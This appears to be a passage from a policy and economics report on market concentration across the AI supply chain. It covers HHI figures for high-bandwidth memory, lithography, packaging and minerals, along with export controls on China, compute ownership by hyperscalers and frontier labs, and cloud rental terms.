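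These are judgements, not measurements, but they help to explain which powers a holder has. The power to withhold an input depends on its excludability, while the powers to observe users and enforce conditions on them depend more on its detectability and quantifiability. A company that publishes an algorithm can no longer withhold it, observe who uses it or enforce conditions on them.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the case for governing AI through compute. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Even after finding it, regulators would need the owner's help to learn what runs there, since most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and this raises privacy problems. Training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to detect. The case is also much stronger for training than for use. Running one copy of a finished model takes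 relatively little compute, so control over large clusters does little to stop someone who already has the weights.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The usual measure of how few holders a market has is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of the holders' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives large holders extra weight. The index is 10,000, its maximum, when one company has the whole market, and 100 when a hundred companies have 1 per cent each.

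High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, has three suppliers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares in the last quarter of 2025 as 57 per cent for SK Hynix, 22 for Samsung and 21 for Micron. The index is therefore

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, here about 2.4. This is lower than the actual count of three because one firm is much larger than the others.

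The index can change quickly. By the second quarter of 2026 the shares were 50, 33 and 18 per cent (they add up to 101 because of rounding), which gives an index of about 3,900, the equivalent of 2.6 equal-sized firms. How the market is defined matters at least as much. High-bandwidth memory is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. For all DRAM in the same quarter the index was about 2,750, because the wider market includes the Chinese company CXMT and some smaller producers. The narrower market is the right one for an AI chip designer, who can't use ordinary DRAM in place of high-bandwidth memory, but the wider one may be right for a memory maker deciding what to produce.

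### A price rise or a cutoff

The HHI doesn't measure how much harm a holder could do by raising its price. That depends on how large a share of the buyer's costs goes on the input. If p is the input's price, x the amount that goes into each unit of the product, and C the cost of the unit, the cost share is

θ = p·x / C

and for small changes

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

A 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Take a chip that costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 of some material, so θ is 0.001. If the material doubles in price, the chip costs $10,010, an increase of 0.1 per cent. The material's price would have to rise about a hundredfold to add 10 per cent to the chip's cost. But if the material is essential and the supply stops, the manufacturer can't make the chip at all. Akimitsu concludes that for the minerals in computing hardware, the danger is a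 cutoff and not a price rise.

Price matters a great deal for inputs that make up a large share of total cost. Akimitsu cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If servers doubled in price, owning the data centre would cost 60 per cent more. Electricity is the largest cost of operating a model, but a small share of the total once the hardware is included.

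When an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, a high price for it does buyers little harm and is easier to charge. A chipmaker won't redesign a $10,000 product to save $10. The holder of a cheap but essential material may therefore be able to earn a very high margin that its customers hardly notice, which gives it a commercial reason to keep supplying them. That reason is weaker for a government that wants a political concession, because it cares less about the margin.

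### Two surveys from 2026

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for successive layers of AI production from public data as of July 2026. These are the main results:

| Layer | Whose shares Akimitsu counts | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Model providers on one platform | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Companies, by revenue | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | 4,174 | 2.4 |
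| Advanced packaging | Companies | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Companies | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Advanced packaging joins processors to their memory, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the smallest circuit patterns. Concentration generally rises upstream, away from the companies that get most of the public attention. Akimitsu adds that for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in reserves, higher in mining and highest in refining.

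Akimitsu leaves out the combined share of small holders when a source doesn't list them separately, so each figure is a lower bound. Several figures therefore reflect little more than the leader's share. The 8,100 for packaging, for example, is just the square of TSMC's 90 per cent. If a single rival had the remaining 10 per cent, the index would be 8,200.

The figure for models is the least reliable. It covers a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19 per cent of the use and no other reached 16 per cent. The figure leaves out people who chat with a model in its developer's own app and businesses that buy directly from the developer. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their use more widely than most. Akimitsu calls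 the number a proxy. A second index for models, about 490, counts the organisations that release them, which gives a little-used model the same weight as a very popular one.

The unit of counting also changes, from companies in the downstream layers to countries for minerals. Counted by the developer's country, the index for model releases was about 5,500 in 2026, based on only 23 models. In 2025, when China released 48 per cent of 164 models and the United States 41 per cent, it was about 4,000. For memory, counting by country raises the index from 4,174 to 6,682, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. If every layer is counted by country, concentration still rises upstream, but much less steeply than in the table.

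Cen and colleagues approached the question through their map of links between organisations. To build it, they used software that searched Google month by month for news, press releases and company blogs about the 36 developers they started from, and a language model that extracted the ties each document described. Removing names that appeared only once or twice left 4,520 organisations. The extraction seems reliable. In a random sample of 50 ties, the researchers confirmed 45 in full, could not check four because the sources were unavailable, and found one error.

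They then calculated an HHI from each company's share of reported ties. On the 10,000-point scale, where a higher score means more concentration, the index is 540 for compute and hardware, 360 for models, 260 for data and 200 for the whole network of companies. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of all ties, and about 86 per cent in compute.

The figures of 540 and 8,100 measure almost entirely different things. Cen and colleagues' index doesn't include sales. It counts a contract for billions of dollars' worth of chips the same as a small trial, provided somebody wrote about both, and it gives more weight to a tie that is in the news in many different months. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. The method also misses monopolists with few customers. ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines,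 isn't among the fifteen best-connected organisations, while Snowflake, a data-software company, is eighth. Snowflake was one of the 36 names the search started with.

This difference in counting largely explains why the two surveys disagree about models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have many partners and attract heavy press coverage, so they dominate a count of ties, even though customers could still divide their use among a dozen providers. Akimitsu's market shares are more useful for judging who could cut off whom. Cen and colleagues' map is better for tracing whom a cutoff would affect, because it shows who depends on whom.

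Cen and colleagues also report that concentration has risen since 2023, but their evidence is mixed. The share of the top tenth and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, have both risen. But their third measure, the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI, has also risen, which means concentration has fallen by that measure.

### Concentration without market power

Economists have long warned against inferring market power directly from market shares. *Macroeconomics and Market Power* (Syverson, 2019) defines market power as a firm's ability to influence its selling price, and points out that concentration is an outcome of competition rather than a cause of it.

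In one standard model, high concentration does go with high margins. In a Cournot market, where firms sell identical goods and each chooses how much to produce, a firm's margin as a fraction of the price equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. Weighting the firms by their shares and adding up gives

average margin = HHI / ε

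with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. If the high-bandwidth memory market worked this way, an index of 0.417 would mean an average margin of 42 per cent of the price with an elasticity of 1, but only about 10 per cent with an elasticity of 4. Even in the model that suits the index best, it is only half of the answer.

In other models, stronger competition raises concentration. Syverson describes a market in which firms with different costs sell similar but not identical products. When buyers find it easier to switch, high-cost firms lose customers and low-cost firms grow. Fiercer competition lowers margins, but concentration rises because fewer firms survive. Chicago Booth's *Does America Have an Antitrust Problem* makes the same point about phone companies, where weak providers had more to fear once customers could keep their numbers when they switched. It also quotes the economist Luigi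 Zingales's related view that a company with a large market share may have to behave competitively if it fears new entrants.

*On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI* (Miller, Berry and colleagues, 2022) explains that supply and demand determine both price and concentration. A correlation between the two across markets therefore doesn't show that one causes the other.

Memory sellers, for example, gained a great deal of pricing power while their market became less concentrated. On Counterpoint Research's figures, the concentration index for all DRAM fell from about 3,100 to 2,750 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Over the same year the market grew by 385 per cent, presumably in revenue. Memory factories take years to build, so output can't have grown nearly fivefold, and most of the increase must have come from higher prices. Sellers gained this power because demand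 outran what their factories could make.

Akimitsu answers the warning by arguing that concentration figures mislead mainly when the market is defined too broadly, and that each layer in the survey is a narrow step for which users have few or no substitutes. This addresses the boundary problem fairly well, at least for lithography and packaging. It doesn't address entry, powerful buyers, or sellers who would lose too much by refusing to sell, and Akimitsu concedes the first two. An HHI near 10,000 shows that there are few holders, but the other conditions for leverage need separate evidence.

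### What antitrust can reach

Competition law is the traditional remedy for concentrated markets, but Akimitsu argues that it can't reach the most concentrated layers of AI production. One reason is that American merger rules depend on changes in concentration. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30 per cent of the market. Akimitsu treats 1,800 as the point at which the presumption begins, but the merger must also raise the index by more than 100.

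When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. A merger of Samsung's and Micron's memory businesses at the end of 2025 would have added 2 × 22 × 21 = 924 points and easily met the test. Nocke and Whinston (2022) find theoretical and empirical grounds for screening mergers only by the change in the index, not its level.

These merger rules don't apply to a company that reached its position by building a better machine rather than by merging. They can't apply at an index of 10,000, because there is no competitor left to buy and the index can't go any higher. Akimitsu adds that a merger review can't create a second lithography company or exercise legal authority over a foreign state's refining capacity.

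The claim is too broad for some of the middle layers. By Akimitsu's own figures, Nvidia alone supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training and inference. That share implies an index of at least 7,400, but Nvidia is an American company, so American courts have jurisdiction over it. Competition authorities also review mergers between foreign companies that sell in their markets, and they can act against a dominant firm that abuses its position. They could in principle limit foreclosure by ordering such a firm to treat its customers equally, but they can't give those customers a second supplier.

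Governments try to steer investment in new sources with subsidies, purchase guarantees and export controls. Akimitsu considers new sources feasible for many minerals because the concentration arises in refining, and other countries could build refineries. China has about 1 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines most of the metal. An established producer can, however, cut its price until a newcomer's plant closes. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

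## Chips and the machines and materials that make them

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI accelerators but owns no chip factory. It relies on other companies for every step after design, and those companies depend on a few toolmakers and on refined metals that come mostly from China. The latest shares below come from Epoch AI for logic (an estimate), Counterpoint Research for memory, and Akimitsu for everything else.

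| Step | Largest suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | 74 per cent together (2025) |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100 per cent |
| Fabrication of advanced logic | TSMC | about 90 per cent (2025) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50, 33 and 18 per cent (mid-2026) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90 per cent (2025) |
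| Primary gallium | China | 99 per cent (2025) |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90 per cent (2024) |

The often repeated figure that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips comes from a 2021 source. It measures production by location rather than by company, and TSMC now also has factories in Arizona.

### From a design to a finished accelerator

Designers describe a chip's circuits in code. Design software turns the code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks that every signal will arrive on time. A company that began selling such software would need confidential data about each factory's manufacturing process, and few customers would risk an expensive chip on untested tools. In mid-2025 the US government blocked sales of the software to China for about five weeks.

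Lithography then prints the layout onto a silicon wafer. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

d = k · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process and can go down to about 0.3. Deep-ultraviolet machines, the older kind, have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12. (Names such as "3-nanometre process" are product labels and don't match any dimension on the chip.)

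EUV light is hard to produce and handle. The machine makes it by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb the light, so extremely smooth mirrors guide it through a vacuum. A rival to ASML would have to reproduce all this along with a network of specialised suppliers. Customers can still delay buying ASML's newest machines, despite its monopoly. ASML already sells a version with a higher numerical aperture, but TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to use it, when chief executive C.C. Wei expects the cost to suit mass production, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

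Manufacturers make chips by repeating lithography, etching and coating over dozens of layers. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, yet TSMC has about nine-tenths of the market for advanced chips, so owning the machines is not enough. Much of the difficulty is in raising yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, which takes years of production. Money is another barrier. TSMC expects to spend $60 to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and has about 25 building projects under way. Adding capacity also takes time, even for TSMC, whose newly planned 3-nanometre factory in Tainan won't start volume production until the first half of 2028. Elon Musk's companies have their own chip-factory project, Terafab, and TSMC is discussing a partnership on condition that TSMC runs the factory.

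High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because its DRAM chips are stacked and connected by wires running vertically through them. A new memory factory costs $15 to $20 billion and takes several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. A supplier also has to pass its customers' tests. The analyst newsletter techsoda reports in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* that Nvidia certified all three makers for HBM4, the newest generation, in June 2026. Early estimates gave SK Hynix 60 to 70 per cent of the memory for Nvidia's Rubin chips and Samsung 20 to 30 per cent. Nvidia has some power over its suppliers because it decides which ones qualify and how much to buy from each.

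The last step is advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the logic and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC can now mass-produce packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and Wei doubts that any other company can. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB.

Packaging is almost as concentrated as lithography, but companies can expand it much faster. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk that capacity may reach at least 200,000 in 2027. It also reports waits of seven to nine months or more for the equipment, which are long for a buyer but shorter than the time it takes to build a memory factory.

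### Which part is scarce

Every accelerator of a given design needs fixed amounts of logic, memory and packaging, and extra logic can't make up for missing memory. If L, H and P are the available supplies of the three, and l, h and p the amounts in one chip, the number of finished chips is

N = min(L/l, H/h, P/p)

Only the smallest of the three ratios limits output, so the bottleneck moves as suppliers expand. Packaging was the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and memory became the main limit as packaging capacity grew. Newer chips made the memory shortage worse. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and its older H200 has 141, so the same supply of memory is enough for fewer than half as many B300s as H200s.

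The supply of advanced logic wafers limited AI chip production less than the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM.

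By late 2026 all three parts were in short supply. Wang (2026) quotes Wei's July description of packaging in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In October TSMC said that supply would be even tighter in 2027 and that its total capacity had usually grown by less than 10 per cent a year over its history, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean news report. Shortages of smaller parts can also stop production. Broadcom, which helps other companies design AI chips, is short of optical components and printed circuit boards as well as wafers, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). Governments mostly overlook such parts. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 137 elements and find that a third of them appear in none of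 the 117 policy documents they reviewed.

Memory is probably still the tightest of the three. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that most of the big new factories won't open until 2028, and that SK Hynix says the shortage could last through 2030. SK Hynix profits from the shortage and has reason to encourage early orders. Investors seem less sure, since its shares had fallen by about half from their peak earlier in the year, partly on fears that AI spending would slow.

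### How sellers ration memory and packaging

Memory chips are rationed partly by price. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was again nearly five times that of a year earlier, although shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's figures.

Even a buyer willing to pay may get nothing. By August 2026 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all their DRAM and HBM for 2027. 鲍 describes the process in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*. Large customers sign contracts for three to five years and pay deposits. Each maker then tells its buyers how much they will get, usually 60 to 70 per cent of what they wanted, and gives cloud and AI companies priority over makers of phones and PCs. Some smaller firms did not know that the makers divided up the next year's output in July and August, and those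 that knew kept quiet to avoid attracting competition.

Some of the largest buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines in them. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which CSIS estimates is about 40 per cent of world output. In June 2026 American carmakers, medical-device manufacturers and telecoms companies asked their government to act on the shortage.

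Memory makers also ration supply by choosing what to produce. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories, and CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes all three companies as favouring HBM. Their incentive to do so may be weakening, because in the third quarter of 2026 HBM revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier while revenue from the standard memory in PCs and servers rose about sixfold. If ordinary memory becomes more profitable than HBM, AI chip designers will have to pay more to keep the factories making HBM.

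A rise in the price of memory, unlike a rise in the price of gallium, can raise chipmakers' costs noticeably. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52 to 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and the end of 2025, so a 10 per cent rise in its price now adds about 6 per cent to the cost of the parts.

TSMC faces similar choices about logic and packaging. Nvidia and Apple get the largest allocations, and Amazon's chip unit has recently gained more 3-nanometre capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD's share of packaging will rise in 2027 and Nvidia's will fall. TSMC has also reportedly considered raising its packaging price by 20 per cent. It could probably charge much more, but it has reason to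 keep several large customers in business, because a single dominant buyer could bargain harder.

### Nvidia and the chips that cloud companies design

Nvidia sells about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, but Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs mainly for its own data centres. Amazon does the same with a chip called Trainium. Sales figures can miss chips that companies make for themselves, so Nvidia's market share overstates its control over the world's compute.

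Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents, based only on each chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second relative to an Nvidia H100. This measure works fairly well for training but less well for inference, where memory speed often matters more. It also does not account for software quality.

A company that designs its own accelerator avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, the kind of mark-up that Spengler described, and can fit the chip to its own models. But it must pay for the design, write the software and use enough chips to recover the cost, which only a few firms can do. Nvidia's advantage is that researchers everywhere already write for its software, CUDA, and that buyers can easily resell or rent out its chips. In-house designs haven't stopped Nvidia's growth. Its quarterly revenue was up 103 per cent in November 2026, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return,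 forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026).

Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's prices by designing their own chips, but they still depend on TSMC and the memory makers, and they compete directly with Nvidia for those suppliers' output. Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from roughly 45 per cent at the start of 2024 to more than 75 per cent at the end of 2025.

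### What the United States and its allies withhold from China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Its foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology, so Washington can stop TSMC in Taiwan from making AI chips for a Chinese customer. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older tools. The United States added HBM to its controls in December 2024.

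The most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the US government thinks chips may be reaching China through these countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. The rule also covers remote use of chips in foreign data centres, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

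The rule also requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without official approval is a restricted AI chip, and it leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. Without such checks, chips can still reach companies that manufacturers are barred from supplying. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

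Smuggling has weakened the controls, but nobody knows by exactly how much. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip implied by Sastry and colleagues' figures for H100 clusters, this would be about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer chips if some of the power goes to cooling or the chips are newer models that draw more. This is one firm's estimate of a hidden trade. House Democrats are seeking records on the Megaspeed case, an investigation into possible diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

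Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for 33 years, resigned on 12 November 2026 after days of political scrutiny over China. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Nvidia then set up a board committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. The Star's *Jensen Huang's departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggests that American policy may harden further as Congress debates the annual defence bill.

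Supporters of the controls argue that frontier AI has military uses and that less compute means slower progress. Huang called the controls a failure in 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese companies and their government to build up local suppliers. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports much the same argument from Chinese experts. Both sides could be right, since the controls could reduce China's access to compute for several years and also lead it to stop needing foreign chips sooner. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly China can replace foreign suppliers at each step of chip production.

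The controls also helped American companies. China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024, and shutting it out of the market left more of the scarce supply for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

### China's own chain

China has a company at almost every step of chip production. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, SMIC makes their logic, and CXMT is the country's leading maker of DRAM. China is weakest in lithography and high-bandwidth memory.

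SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with deep-ultraviolet light. By the formula above, one exposure prints features of about 43 nanometres, compared with 12 for EUV. SMIC gets finer patterns by splitting a layer into several exposures, and has made 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei this way since at least 2023. Each extra exposure takes up machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the previous one, so each machine produces fewer chips, more of them are defective, and mass production is expensive.

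Chinese companies first relied on stockpiles of HBM. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just as the ban arrived. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 875,000 chips if all of it went to them. Once the stockpiles run out, CXMT has to supply the HBM instead.

CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 5 to 9 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and its revenue rose by 613 per cent, according to 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Most of the revenue growth came from the worldwide shortage, so it does not prove that the controls have backfired. The whole market grew about 4.7-fold and CXMT's revenue about 7.1-fold, so its gains against competitors account for a factor of only about 1.5. Counterpoint expects the company to lose share as its rivals ship more HBM4, where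 the Korean firms are well ahead.

The shortage may still help China in the longer run. American and Korean companies are bidding up the price of memory, which has made their Chinese competitor CXMT much richer. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was almost 90 per cent, which gives it a lot of money to spend on developing HBM.

### Gallium and rare earths

China's strongest position is in refined metals. When its export licensing rules for gallium and germanium took effect in August 2023, its recorded exports of both fell to zero that month, then resumed as officials approved applications. China later banned sales of both metals to the United States, but suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, initially for about a year. In April 2025 it also began requiring licences for seven rare earths, metals used mainly in strong magnets, and within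 weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines for lack of parts.

The effect on AI would be less direct than one might expect from these concentration figures, because the logic in an accelerator is silicon. Gallium goes mainly into power electronics, radio chips and the lasers that carry data between machines, and rare-earth magnets go into motors, disk drives and factory equipment. A long cutoff would therefore first affect the parts around the accelerator, which data centres also need, though manufacturers could draw on stocks for a while.

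China's hold on gallium comes from processing. Gallium has no ore of its own and occurs as a trace in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Akimitsu reports that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand years of production at the 2025 rate. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate between bauxite and aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium. They could recover it by adding equipment. One study Akimitsu cites puts the potential gallium supply from bauxite and zinc at five times current output.

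Rare earths will be harder to replace. China has 52 per cent of known reserves, mines 69 per cent of the ore and processes 90 per cent, so geology explains some of its position but not most of its dominance in refining. Brazil has a quarter of the reserves and produces almost nothing. A new mine usually takes a decade or more from discovery to first output, and the ore then needs a refinery. Users have few alternatives in the meantime. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect less than 5 per cent of old rare-earth magnets.

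## Data centres, cloud computing and the money behind them

Finished AI chips go into data centres, where one company often owns them and another uses them. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, who decide what runs on the smaller companies' chips.

Over a longer period, what matters most is who can decide what the chips do next. An owner that uses its own chips can move them between projects at once, but one that has rented them out usually has to wait until the contract ends. Until then, the tenant can switch the chips between training and inference, but it has no claim on them afterwards.

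### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These owners of very large data centres are called hyperscalers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

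Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI uses the sellers' revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia and the other designers sold, then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI then compares those shares with the buyers' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 per cent for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its fast-growing budget with Nvidia, which seemed unlikely.

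The published numbers are medians from simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses "own" loosely, because outside investors have a stake in some of the data centres it attributes to technology companies, and other sites are collateral for loans.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Five per cent of the world total is about 1 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips could amount to as many as 1.2 million H100s. If most of them had arrived by the end of 2025, they would roughly double China's holding. Even then, all Chinese companies together would have less than half as much computing power as Google.

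### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
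| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

SpaceXAI, formerly a separate company called xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The estimated range for its number of chips is narrow because most of them are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate OpenAI's number of chips.

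The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other Google work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos people see. OpenAI may have used more compute than DeepMind, even though OpenAI owns very little hardware and Google owns more than any other company.

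The five developers' medians add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet fully installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the developers used 51 per cent.

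Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five frontier labs probably used less than half of AI compute. The shorter delay seems more realistic, since CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year. The estimates leave out the chips on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add 5 percentage points to the labs' share.

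Smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific models probably account for most of the rest. A frontier developer that needs more compute quickly can try to outbid these users instead of waiting for new chips. These figures are a year old, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, so the absolute numbers must be much higher today.

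### What a landlord can do to a tenant

OpenAI rents computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Cloud providers can raise their prices when a contract is renewed, or charge more for extra capacity. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year. Developers with long fixed-price contracts avoided the increase until they needed more chips than they had reserved.

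Anthropic needed more compute and bought it under expensive short-term contracts, which contributed to its third-quarter loss. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the company's filing, calculates that compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

A cloud provider also decides which customers to serve first. In its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a further warning that these suppliers could learn about Anthropic's plans from the compute it rents.

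Late delivery of data-centre capacity is expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the facility's lifetime, or over 5 per cent of the facility's value. A tenant that had planned a training run there could also fall a model generation behind.

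The length of the contract determines how soon the landlord can change the terms or refuse to continue. A long contract protects the tenant from eviction, but the tenant may have to keep paying even if its own customers leave. A short contract lets either side leave sooner, which benefits the landlord more during a shortage because it can easily find another tenant.

Tenants can protect themselves by making it easier to switch providers. Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in different clouds. Such software helps only if another provider has spare capacity.

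Anthropic is also setting up dedicated data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct. The company reserves the buildings early and commits to the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. Partners find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the chips for five years, at a total cost of $125.2 billion before interest. Although Anthropic will still be renting its compute, the programme makes it less dependent on competitors.

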